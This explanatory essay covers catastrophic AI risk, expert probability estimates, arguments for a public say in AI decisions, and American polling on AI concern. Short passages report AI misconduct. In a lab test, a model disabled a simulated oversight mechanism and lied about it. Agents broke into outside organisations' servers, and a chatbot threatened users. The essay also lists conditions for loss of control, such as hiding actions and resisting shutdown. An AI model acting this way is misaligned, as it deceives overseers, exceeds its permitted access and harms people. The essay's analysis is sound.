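# The Public's Role in Preventing Catastrophic Harm from AI

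## Catastrophic AI harm, and who decides about it

Catastrophic AI harm is harm from artificial intelligence (AI) on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control or human extinction. People could cause it deliberately or by accident, and an AI system could cause it through its own conduct. It has not happened. The mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, as Veiga (2026) recalls in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*. For decades, outside science fiction, mostly specialists worried about this. In 2023, more than 350 researchers and executives, including the heads of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

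Researchers set different thresholds for "catastrophic", and any estimate of the risk depends on the threshold. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about outcomes that kill more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or do civilisation-scale damage, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, set the threshold at the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years, or about 800 million people. A loss of more than $100 billion in which nobody dies would count for Saeri and colleagues, but it is not catastrophic AI harm as defined above.

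### How it could happen

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, sorts the dangers into malicious use, accidents inside organisations, systems that escape control, and a race between developers.

Malicious use, or misuse, requires a person who wants to do harm. In 2022, researchers used an AI system meant for medical research to find toxic molecules instead, and in a few hours it generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. Making a weapon from such a list would still be difficult, because someone would have to produce the substance, keep it stable and spread it. An engineered disease is the greater fear because germs, unlike poisons, reproduce.

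AI can cause harm that nobody intended. OpenAI researchers once accidentally trained a language model (a system that produces text) to give "maximally bad output". The Center for AI Safety uses the case to show the effect of a simple bug in a reward function, the score that training pushes a model to raise. A model that can only write text does limited damage when this happens, but the same mistake in a system that runs a power grid could do much more.

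Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes three conditions for this to happen. The system would need certain abilities, such as hiding what it is doing, carrying out long plans and resisting shutdown. It would also need a tendency to use them against people's intentions, which researchers call misalignment. This can arise when training rewards a goal slightly different from the one the developers had in mind. Finally, somebody would have to give the system access to important resources, such as the internet or a cloud computing account.

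Researchers have seen small versions of this in laboratories. In one test, they told a model to reach a goal "at all costs". The model disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and, when confronted, made false statements about what it had done. The experimenters caught this behavior, and their instruction had more or less encouraged it, so the test is better evidence that the model can act this way than that it tends to.

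A race between developers makes all of the above more likely. A company that holds back a model for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful rival. When Microsoft launched its AI-powered search engine in 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that "a race starts today". Days later, the search engine's chatbot was threatening users. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues consulted rated competition between developers 3.49 on a five-point scale of expected severity, the same as dangerous abilities in the systems themselves.

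People already live with everyday harms from AI, such as fraud with faked voices, biased decisions about loans or jobs, and lost work. These harms are important and can ruin lives, but they differ from catastrophes in the evidence available. Investigators can count fraud cases and victims can go to court, whereas researchers studying loss of control have to rely on theory, modelling and laboratory tests like the one above. A society can also learn from a wave of fraud and write better rules, which would be impossible after an extinction. Some harms fall into both categories. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study gave inequality and unemployment more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results within five years, even if companies and governments take sensible precautions, though on a scale that counts money as well as lives.

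### How likely experts think it is

Experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates by well-known figures ranging from under 0.01% (the AI pioneer Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Lists of such estimates deserve some suspicion because the people on them answered different questions at different times. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, often appears on them with 25%, but according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), his figure was for things going "really, really badly", which doesn't necessarily mean that everyone dies.

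It is more informative to put one question to many people. The Forecasting Research Institute did so in May and June 2026, when it asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity. The answers depended heavily on how fast the technology moves:

| If AI progress up to 2030 is | by 2030 | by 2050 | by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| slow (AI remains a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
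| rapid (AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These are medians, so half the experts gave a higher number and half a lower one. The typical expert's estimate is far from both the highest and the lowest on the celebrity list. But no regulator would accept a drug or a reactor with a 10% chance of killing a tenth of humanity.

Part of the disagreement comes from different thresholds for catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave "dangerous capabilities" a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. This is far above the 1% in the table, partly because their definition includes an event that kills a million people, or one that kills nobody but causes large enough financial losses. When the Forecasting Research Institute lowered its own threshold to 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, its median expert gave a 62% chance by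 2050.

The rest is real disagreement, which Bengio and colleagues attribute to differing expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will use them. The institute's forecasters also disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into taking protective measures before the death toll could come near 10%.

Many researchers worry more about other harms from AI. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports on a University College London survey that asked AI researchers in more than 90 countries what worried them most about AI. Of about 3,700 answers, only 3% named existential risk (the risk of extinction or something as final), while 11% named malicious use, 9% misinformation and 7% jobs. This is a useful corrective to the headlines, but it doesn't measure how likely researchers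 think a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% can consistently worry more about fraud, which is certain to happen.

### Where AI stands, and who steers it

In December 2026 the most capable AI systems work as agents, which take a goal, plan the steps and carry them out on a computer with little supervision. Axios reported in September that in a year they had made great leaps in autonomy, hacking and speeding up AI research. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by employees of AI companies, says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating that research. During tests in 2026, models from several companies broke into the systems of real outside organisations. Bengio and colleagues had judged in February that current systems could not yet cause a loss of control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) repeated that judgement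 in September, but it rests on evidence from before December 2025, which predates the break-ins. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, doubts that any company has solved alignment (getting a system to pursue what people intend) and monitoring well enough to continue at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

SCAI's *Mitigating Catastrophic Risks & Ongoing Harms*, a discussion paper from a conference in Singapore, raises the question "Who decides if the risk is worth taking, and how?" For the most part, frontier developers decide. These are the companies that build the most capable general AI models of their time, and there are few of them because building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. When OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of the start-up Hugging Face, OpenAI itself chose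 to pause parts of its development. Investors influence these decisions through what they fund. Axios reported that Anthropic's planned stock market listing could value the company at $2 trillion, and a company valued that highly has a lot to lose by falling behind. A few governments can overrule both developers and investors. On 12 June 2026, the US government suspended access by any foreign national to two of Anthropic's models. But President Trump has resisted a general slowdown for fear that China would gain an advantage, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. China's leader, Xi Jinping, warned in July that AI must not evade human control.

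### The public, and the positions it can act from

Saeri and colleagues asked their experts who is most exposed to the risks of AI and who bears most responsibility for dealing with them. The experts judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, but placed responsibility mainly on developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies, so most of the people exposed to the risks do not control them.

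The public means people with no official or commercial power over AI development, when they act as voters, users, workers, neighbours, parents or witnesses. Civil society means organised groups outside government and business, such as campaigns, unions, churches, charities and professional bodies. Each role gives people a different way to influence those who decide, and people have already acted in all of them.

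- Voters choose who makes the law. Americans did so in the midterm elections of November 2026, after campaigns in which data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on, had taken a prominent role.
- Users can complain or leave. In August 2025 OpenAI removed an older model, GPT-4o, from its chatbot ChatGPT; customers protested, and within days the company restored it for those who paid. They wanted a product they liked, not a safer one, but the company moved.
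- Workers can speak up together. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research.
- Neighbours can object to what a company wants to build beside them. Residents of Tucson, Arizona, fought a data centre scheme called Project Blue in 2025, and the city council voted unanimously against it.
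- Parents can go to court. Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued the chatbot company Character.AI in 2024 after the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters.
- Witnesses can tell outsiders what they saw inside. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives"; his post drew more than 110 million views. In Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) he appears insisting that his colleagues' fear of AI is "not a marketing stunt".
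- Members of a group can turn up. A small band of people with signs calling for restrictions on AI stood outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety, in a photograph that accompanies Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

It is hard to say whether the workers' statement comes from the public. Its signatories include Pachocki and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Both help run frontier developers, so they are clearly not members of the public. An engineer with no say over what the company trains next is much closer to being one. The distinction depends on how much power a person has over the technology, and Coxon gave up whatever power he had when he resigned.

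Public opinion is a summary of the answers that a sample of people gave to a pollster's questions on particular days. Ortutay and Sanders report that 64% of Americans think AI is developing too fast, but the people who hold this view may never act on it.

Groups that claim to speak for the public also need separate handling, because their members chose to join. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much self-selection can skew a result. Before a talk on AI existential risk at Harvard University, the median audience member put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment at about 50%. AI researchers asked a very similar question in a 2023 survey gave a median of 5%. The wording differed a little and AI had advanced in the meantime, but much of the gap probably comes from who chose to attend. Members of the general public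 surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave only a 35% chance to a far smaller event, 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. A campaign made up of people like the Harvard audience may be right about the danger, but it has a mandate only from its own members.

### From hearing of a risk to acting on it

People often confuse awareness, concern, salience and mobilisation when they describe how the public responds to a danger. Awareness is knowing that someone has claimed a risk exists, and roughly what the claim is. Concern is worry about the risk, and a person can be very concerned but badly informed. Salience is how highly a person ranks an issue among all those competing for their attention or vote. Someone may fear AI and still choose a candidate based on the price of petrol. Mobilisation is acting on an opinion with others, as the people outside City Hall did.

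A norm is a rule of conduct that people uphold by expecting each other to follow it and disapproving of those who break it, whether or not the law also requires it. For example, most of the international community treats biological weapons as taboo, although the Center for AI Safety points out that some states still run programmes to develop them.

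## The argument for a public role

The case for giving the public a role in preventing catastrophic AI harm rests on four premises:

1. The people who decide on AI development gain from it and do not bear the full loss if it goes wrong.
2. People exposed to a grave risk have a claim to a say in it.
3. The public can influence the decisions in time.
4. Its influence would lower the risk of catastrophe.

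Someone can accept premises 1 and 2 and still reject the conclusion by denying premise 3 or premise 4. If premise 3 is false, the public has a fair complaint but no way to remedy it, and if premise 4 is false, the public has influence but would do better not to use it.

### Premise 1: who gains and who pays

In an invented example, a company can build an AI system that will earn it a profit of $500 billion but has a 2% chance of doing $50 trillion of harm, a bit less than half of what the world produces in a year. The expected harm (the size of the harm times its probability) is 0.02 × $50 trillion = $1 trillion, twice the profit. But if everything the company owns is worth $1 trillion, it can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is 0.02 × $1 trillion = $20 billion. The project is therefore worth $480 billion to the company, and the remaining $980 billion of expected harm falls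 on other people.

Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Liability law can make the company bear some of that cost, but only up to the value of its assets and insurance coverage. In the example, the company would need to have $25 trillion to lose before its expected loss matched its profit, and no company is worth that much.

The example counts only the company's profit as a benefit. Customers gain too, and if the system helps to cure diseases, the total benefit could be much more than $0.5 trillion and the project might be worth the risk. Premise 1 still holds, because the company would go ahead for its $480 billion whether or not everyone else would be better off overall.

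Nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) suggests a way to estimate it. The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and he wants it to do the same for the most severe AI risks. These prices would involve a lot of guesswork, since insurers can study past attacks but not past AI catastrophes. They would at least give people outside the AI companies an estimate to debate.

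The people who run AI companies would die in a human extinction too, which gives them a reason to prevent it and may be part of why the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement on extinction. But this does not fully align their interests with the public's. Catastrophic AI harm also includes an engineered disease that kills tens of millions of people, and the executives whose model helped to design it would probably survive. Even where extinction is the danger, an executive risks one life, like everybody else, but stands to gain a fortune that almost nobody else will get. Competition further weakens the fear of death as a reason to stop, because an executive who expects a rival to build the same system anyway is hardly any safer for stopping.

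Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gives a darker reply in AI Frontiers, the magazine that published Carpenter's article. He alleges that some utilitarians (people who judge actions by the total well-being they produce) at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the universe with blissful AIs. That may be true of a few people, but Premise 1 doesn't depend on it, because ordinary self-interest is enough to support the premise.

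### Premise 2: whether exposure gives people a say

Political theorists call the idea behind premise 2 the all-affected principle, the view that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The idea appears in an old maxim of Roman law, "what touches all should be approved by all". In *After the Revolution?* (1970), the political scientist Robert Dahl thought the all-affected principle was about the best general rule for deciding whom to include.

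Stated so broadly, the principle would give people a say in too many decisions. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined four men who propose marriage to the same woman. Her choice affects all four deeply, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on it. The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that almost any decision could affect almost anyone, so applying the principle consistently would give practically everybody a vote on practically everything. Premise 2 avoids most of this problem because it covers only grave risks, and people have a right not to die from somebody else's project. The suitors have no comparable right to marry the woman.

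A harder objection is that the public lacks expertise. Most people have no useful opinion on how to test a model for dangerous abilities, just as most passengers have none on how to land a plane. But deciding how large a chance of death is acceptable for a given benefit isn't a technical question, and a machine learning researcher has no better claim to answer it than a nurse does. In practice the two kinds of question are hard to separate, because whether people accept a risk depends on how large they believe it is. The public therefore has a reason to listen to experts, but the principle doesn't give experts the right to decide alone.

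An extinction would kill a farmer in Bangladesh as surely as a voter in Ohio, but only the Ohioan helps elect the US Congress. *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, by Weyl, Evans and White, describes a US order of June 2026 that barred foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, even for the company's own foreign employees. Within hours, Anthropic had switched the models off for every customer. People abroad had no vote on either decision. Some theorists prefer an all-subjected principle, which gives a say only to those who must obey a decision. This principle fits existing borders better, but it would exclude most of the people whom an American company's mistake could kill.

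Future people cannot vote, and extinction would mean they never exist, though philosophers disagree about whether that would wrong them. Someone living can speak on their behalf, as the Future Generations Commissioner does in Wales. But the commissioner can only advise public bodies and review what they do, and has no way to ask future people what they want.

The most awkward difficulty is consent. Patients who dislike the odds can stay out of a medical trial, but nobody can stay out of a risk of extinction. If 60% of people accepted a 2% chance of catastrophe in exchange for better medicine, they would be accepting it for the other 40% and for everyone's children. Requiring unanimous consent would not solve this, because one person could then block a cure for millions of people who are also affected by the decision. Democracies usually settle such conflicts by majority vote, within limits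 that protect individual rights. Premise 2 therefore supports giving the public a say, but not giving each person a veto.

### Premise 3: whether the public can influence decisions in time

The best-known evidence against premise 3 is Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's 2014 paper, *Testing Theories of American Politics*. Gilens had collected survey questions about 1,779 policy changes proposed in the United States between 1981 and 2002. For each proposal, he estimated support among people with low, middle and high incomes, and checked whether it became law within four years. He also recorded the positions of 43 prominent interest groups. Gilens and Page included the preferences of middle-income citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups in one statistical model, and concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence".

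The word "independent" matters here. Average citizens often got what they wanted, but on this account only because the affluent or organised groups wanted it too. Political scientists call this "democracy by coincidence". If it describes AI policy, the 64% of Americans who think AI is developing too fast will get their way only when the affluent or organised groups agree with them.

Critics of the study mainly point out that rich and average Americans want very similar things. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, stresses that Gilens and Page make a causal claim using data in which the two groups' preferences largely move together. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, counted how often each side prevails. They found that the rich and the middle class agree more than 90% of the time and that, when they disagree, the rich win only a little more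 often. Washington Monthly's *To influence policy you have to be more than rich* (2016) reports Gilens's objection that counting wins can mislead, because the American system favours the status quo and a group that wants no change can win without doing anything. This matters for AI because a developer who wants to carry on benefits when no new law is passed.

The most recent criticism comes from Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*. Before his work with Page, Gilens had tried to get around the overlap by looking only at proposals on which support among rich and poor differed by more than ten percentage points. Four invented proposals show how this can go wrong:

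| Invented proposal | Support among the poor | Support among the rich | Chance of becoming law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 35% | 30% |
| B | 40% | 55% | 40% |
| C | 60% | 45% | 25% |
| D | 80% | 65% | 35% |

Between A and B, and again between C and D, 20 points more support from the poor goes with a 10-point better chance of a law. But a straight line fitted through all four proposals is flat, as if the views of the poor made no difference, while the same line for the rich slopes upwards. This happens because A and B, which the rich like better than the poor do, have the least support among the poor but pass more easily for some other reason (business groups may want them, for instance). This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern inside each group disappears when the groups are combined.

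Enns found the same pattern in Gilens's real data. He then simulated a country in which rich and poor had equal influence, and Gilens's method wrongly gave the poor almost none. But when he simulated a country in which only the rich had influence, the corrected method wrongly gave the poor some. He also found that the model Gilens and Page used is very sensitive to an assumption about errors in the survey estimates. He concludes that the data cannot show which income group the government listens to.

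Enns found that the support of the public as a whole predicted new laws at least as well as the positions of business groups did. This gives premise 3 some support, but less than it seems to, because the views of the general public and the affluent correlate at 0.95 in the same data (1 would be a perfect match). A government that listened only to the affluent would therefore produce much the same result. The statistician Andrew Gelman raised a related doubt with Enns in *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires…"?* (2026). He accepts the methodological point but still thinks that rich people have more say, which is how he believes most readers understood the original finding. Enns answered that many people took the finding literally, and that if it were literally true, the general public could do nothing. Enns had earlier agreed with Gilens, in *Reconsidering the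 Middle*, that democracy by coincidence can be worrying even when most people get their way.

None of these studies covers the people who matter most for AI, the founders and main investors of frontier developers. Gilens's "affluent" citizens are at the 90th income percentile, which in 2022 meant a family income of just over $155,000, about what two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, earn together. The founders and investors are far richer, and their influence could be much greater than what Gilens measured.

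Some campaigners have a different answer to Gilens and Page. They argue that lobbying and donations work best while an issue is technical and few voters follow it. Once voters start asking candidates about it, a politician may lose more votes by siding with a donor than the donation can win back. According to research cited by Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, elites and institutions mostly determine policy on issues of low salience. In their survey of five countries, people ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues think that raising AI's salience could change policy, and point to nearly 300 American interest groups that researchers have credited with a measurable policy result since 1945. There is no matching count of the groups that failed.

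The claim about loud disputes is plausible, but it doesn't account for Gilens and Page's findings. Pollsters seldom ask a national sample about obscure rules, and the questions in Gilens's data included loud disputes such as cuts to Medicare (public health insurance for the elderly) and a fence along the whole Mexican border. The claim is also hard to test, because people may be tempted to call a dispute loud only after the voters have won it.

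Speed may be a bigger obstacle than money. Gilens allowed each proposal four years to become law. According to *Secure What Is Already Here* (Lee, 2026), Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told reporters in September 2026 that Congress has maybe a year. Lee doubts that people believe such warnings, because nobody seems to be cashing in their retirement savings. This is weak evidence, because someone who sees a 10% chance of dying within a decade, the figure Hinton called "not unreasonable", still needs a pension in the other 90% of cases. *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026) describes governments that were mostly debating, drafting and waiting in September, while OpenAI had paused training for the second time since July.

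Governments can move quickly when they want to, as the June order did by taking effect within hours. Getting a government to want to act usually takes years, and the public could make a difference there if enough people already cared when the time came. The June order is not evidence of public influence.

Premise 3 is weakest in countries without political freedom. People there cannot vote their rulers out, and they take serious risks if they organise a protest or publish a leak. A campaign might slow an AI company in the United States, but worried citizens in China have few ways to slow one there. Enns does cite research showing that even authoritarian governments take account of public opinion.

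### Premise 4: whether public influence would lower the risk

Public pressure can succeed without reducing the danger. Customers got OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o in 2025, but that made nobody safer. A town that rejects a data centre may protect its water supply, but the company can train the same model elsewhere. Pressure can also block things that would help. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) gives the example of resistance to self-driving cars, which it describes as safer than human drivers.

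A common reply is that the public should force politicians to deal with the problem and leave specialists to draft the rules. That would avoid some bad laws, but it wouldn't help when the public has chosen the wrong problem. For example, a well-drafted law on data centres' water use does nothing to prevent people from losing control of AI.

The other main objection is that pressure will slow the careful developers and let a careless one get ahead. Nobody has the numbers needed to tell whether it will, but an invented example can show which ones matter. Suppose that a careful developer has an 80% chance of being first to build a very powerful system, and that the risk of catastrophe is 2% if it gets there first. A careless rival has the other 20% chance, with a 5% risk. The total risk is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 5% = 2.6%. Now suppose that public pressure makes the careful developer spend more time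 on safety, which halves its risk to 1%.

- If the delay cuts its chance of being first to 50%, the total risk rises to 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 5% = 3%.
- If its chance stays above 60%, the pressure has made the world safer.
- If the pressure produces a rule that binds both developers, halves both risks and leaves the order of the race alone, the total falls to 1.3%.

So the objection is strong against pressure on a single company, weaker against a law that covers every company in a country, and strong again against a slowdown by one country alone. President Trump has resisted a slowdown for this last reason, and the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for an international effort to address the problem. Any developer can also make the objection, because each can see itself as the careful one, and if they all do, none of them slows down.

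### A rival view: institutions and resilience first

Kapoor and colleagues would put the effort elsewhere. Their essay, published in November 2026 to launch a research organisation called STABL, sorts responses to AI by whether a person takes two things seriously. The first is how much AI could transform society. The second is the bottlenecks between a clever system and its effects on the world, such as regulation, professional habits and slow organisations.

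Kapoor and colleagues argue that many heads of AI companies see the technology's potential but ignore the bottlenecks. So do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who agree that AI will sweep everything aside and conclude that the main task is to slow it down. Other people see the bottlenecks clearly but want to keep existing institutions as they are. Kapoor and colleagues think too few people take both the potential and the bottlenecks seriously, a position they call the "missing quadrant". In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years. They want to ask how testing could become faster and more efficient, while others would accept the delay or assume that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) will solve the problem.

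They favour using many defences against risk at once, of which alignment is only one. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected. They expect capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want safety to depend on keeping those models out of the wrong hands. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object to preserving the status quo for its own sake.

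This view mainly affects premise 4, because it suggests that citizens could lower the risk more by improving hospitals, courts and regulators than by trying to slow frontier developers. It also makes premise 3 easier to believe, because the public has longer to act if people and organisations set the pace of change. It does not affect premises 1 and 2.

Others have reached similar conclusions. Weyl and colleagues, all three of whom have posts at Microsoft or Google, call for "reverse alignment", or preparing society for AI as well as AI for society. They say this work gets a tiny fraction of the money spent on making systems more capable. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, 2025) proposes a way to assess how vulnerable and resilient a country is to the risks of advanced AI. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that American operators of critical infrastructure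 are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks.

How far to trust the rival view depends partly on how fast AI can improve itself. Kapoor and Narayanan set out an earlier version of that view in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay that compares AI to electricity and the internet. *AI is Not Normal Technology* responds that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and that governance and alignment are urgent. Kapoor and colleagues now say that they take AI's automation of AI research seriously and want to test for it. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents had produced. But a system could greatly speed up research without writing a good paper on its own, and in June 2026 Anthropic released internal data on models that had begun to help build their successors.

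Resilience also protects better against some catastrophes than others. Hospitals that can cope with an engineered disease will save lives whoever made it, and a power grid that engineers can run by hand will limit the damage from a cyberattack. Such defences might give people more time to respond to a loss of control over AI, but they would be no use after human extinction, because nobody would be left to recover.

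## Awareness, concern and priority in public opinion

Politicians learn what the public thinks of AI mostly from polls. A poll can measure four different things: awareness, concern, salience and judged probability (the chance a person gives to an event).

Ruth, an invented respondent, is an 81-year-old retired physics teacher who has read two books about loss of control and can explain the argument. She thinks AI will probably wipe out humanity this century. This doesn't worry her, because she expects to be dead by then and has never dwelt on things she can't change. But AI is one of the two issues that will decide her vote, because a company wants to build a data centre behind her garden. Her answers are consistent, but one pollster will record her as unconcerned about human survival, a second as expecting extinction, and a third as one of the few voters who rank AI highly. Campaigners against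 extinction risk might mistake her for a supporter, though she would be satisfied if the data centre were built elsewhere.

### What people have heard

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,330 American adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July, most of them the same people. When asked "How much, if anything, have you heard, read, or seen" about AI, 78% answered at least "a moderate amount" in the first wave and 76% in the second.

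People's ratings of their own knowledge are lower and depend on the answer options. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 70% of 3,270 adults surveyed in May called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable, up from 64% in 2024. In a March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 45% felt they knew "a great deal" or "a good amount", about the same as a year earlier.

None of these questions measures awareness of catastrophic risk, since someone may have heard a great deal about AI because pupils use it to cheat. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) came closer with a survey of 2,519 adults in October 2025. About 41% at least somewhat agreed that systems such as ChatGPT "can only do what humans tell them to do". People who believe this have either never heard the argument that humans could lose control of AI or have rejected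 it.

People who have heard more about AI are not consistently more or less worried about it. In the summer wave of the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 53% of people who never use AI had heard at least a moderate amount about it, and 54% expected it to harm the country over ten years. Among heavy users, the figures were 91% and 29%. The pattern reversed across age groups. Adults under 30 had heard more about AI than those over 65 and were also more pessimistic, by 47% to 30%. People who dislike AI may avoid using it, so these comparisons can't show how learning about AI affects opinion.

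### How worried they are

In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults released on 30 September, Quinnipiac University asked the most direct question about catastrophe: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight percent were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

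Most polls ask about AI in general. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults in June whether AI's growing use in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, set this beside four other American surveys. He used only surveys that recruit people at random, because polls that anyone can join may go badly wrong. One such poll had 20% of young Americans calling the Holocaust a myth, while Pew got 3% for the same question from a random sample. All five of Roser's surveys had more negative answers than positive ones, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the choices people get. Four of them, with Quinnipiac's figures updated to September, compare as follows:

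| Pollster, 2026 | Choice offered | Negative | Middle | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June | more concerned, more excited, or equally both | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup, May | more harm, more good, or equal amounts | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | negative, positive or equal impact on the US | 39% | 35% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac University, September | more harm or more good in daily life | 53% | not offered | 34% |

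Gallup and Quinnipiac both ask about harm and good from AI, but only Gallup offers a middle answer. Quinnipiac's positive share is nearly four times Gallup's 9%, while its negative share is only 14 points higher. The questions differ in other ways too, but many people in Gallup's middle group probably lean towards AI when they have to choose. A campaigner who quotes the 9% as the share of Americans who like AI is therefore understating support for it.

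When a poll asks about concern and excitement separately, respondents can report both. Texas Scorecard's *Poll finds Americans are increasingly opposed to data center construction* (2026) reports that 80% of the 1,397 respondents to a Quinnipiac poll in March were very or somewhat concerned about AI and 35% were very or somewhat excited, so at least 15% must have been both.

Opinion about the speed of AI is less sensitive to wording. In a poll of 2,140 adults that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC ran on 24–28 September, 64% of Americans said AI is developing too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that only 8% chose "too slow". Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a similar share, 63%, in February, even though Pew also offered "not sure", which 16% chose. Pew's Eileen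 Yam told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that about a fifth of people choose "not sure" on some AI questions. Polls without that option force these people to give an opinion.

The answer scale also affects how much concern a survey appears to show. For *People worry about losing human oversight of AI*, Verasight asked 1,509 American adults in the summer of 2025 how concerned they were about "loss of human oversight in AI use." They could choose from three degrees of concern but only one answer for no concern. The results can be accurately summarized as 31% extremely concerned, 58% at least very concerned, or 85% at least somewhat concerned.

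Cut-offs like these might explain two conflicting figures from the Seismic Foundation. According to a forum post, Seismic found that concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36%, but a paper by Seismic authors reports that it held at about 60%. The Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* announces a survey of more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe but gives none of these numbers. Counting everyone concerned the first time and only the most concerned the second time would produce roughly the fall described in the post, but this explanation is a guess, and the conflict remains unresolved. Without the survey questions, neither figure is good evidence of a trend.

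Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans, with small changes to the question, whether they are more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life. Pew's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports that 37% were more concerned than excited in 2021, 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. The share has stayed between 50% and 52% since then, while AI systems have become far more capable. But because the question is about daily life, someone who has begun to fear extinction from AI and still likes using chatbots might give the same answer as before.

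### How likely they think it is, and where it ranks

Roser takes Quinnipiac's 73% as the share of Americans who believe AI could threaten humanity's survival. That is reasonable if "could" covers any chance above zero, but far fewer people expect it to happen. According to The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled between 29 May and 3 June thought AI was likely to cause human extinction.

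Concern also depends on how bad an outcome would be. *What the UK public thinks about AI*, based on a December 2025 survey of British adults with an effective sample of 2,774, plots how likely people think each danger is against how much it worries them. People see lost privacy and the replacement of low-paid workers as both likely and worrying. Biological weapons and AI control of nuclear weapons also worry them a great deal, but they think these dangers are unlikely. This is a sensible response to a disaster that would be terrible but is probably not coming soon.

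Only 6% of voters polled by The Argument listed AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters polled thought extinction likely but did not list AI. By subtraction, about 2% thought extinction likely and listed AI, and about another 4% listed AI without thinking extinction likely, as someone worried about losing their job might.

"Don't care" is a harsh description of that quarter, since a voter may expect extinction in 2090 but have more immediate worries, such as paying this week's rent. People probably also give AI less priority because the risk seems distant from their own lives. In the Wisconsin survey by Eom and colleagues, 49% thought AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 24% thought so for themselves. Voters who do care have no obvious party to support on the issue. Labow reports that 23% trust the Democrats more on AI, 21% trust the Republicans more, and 39% trust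 neither.

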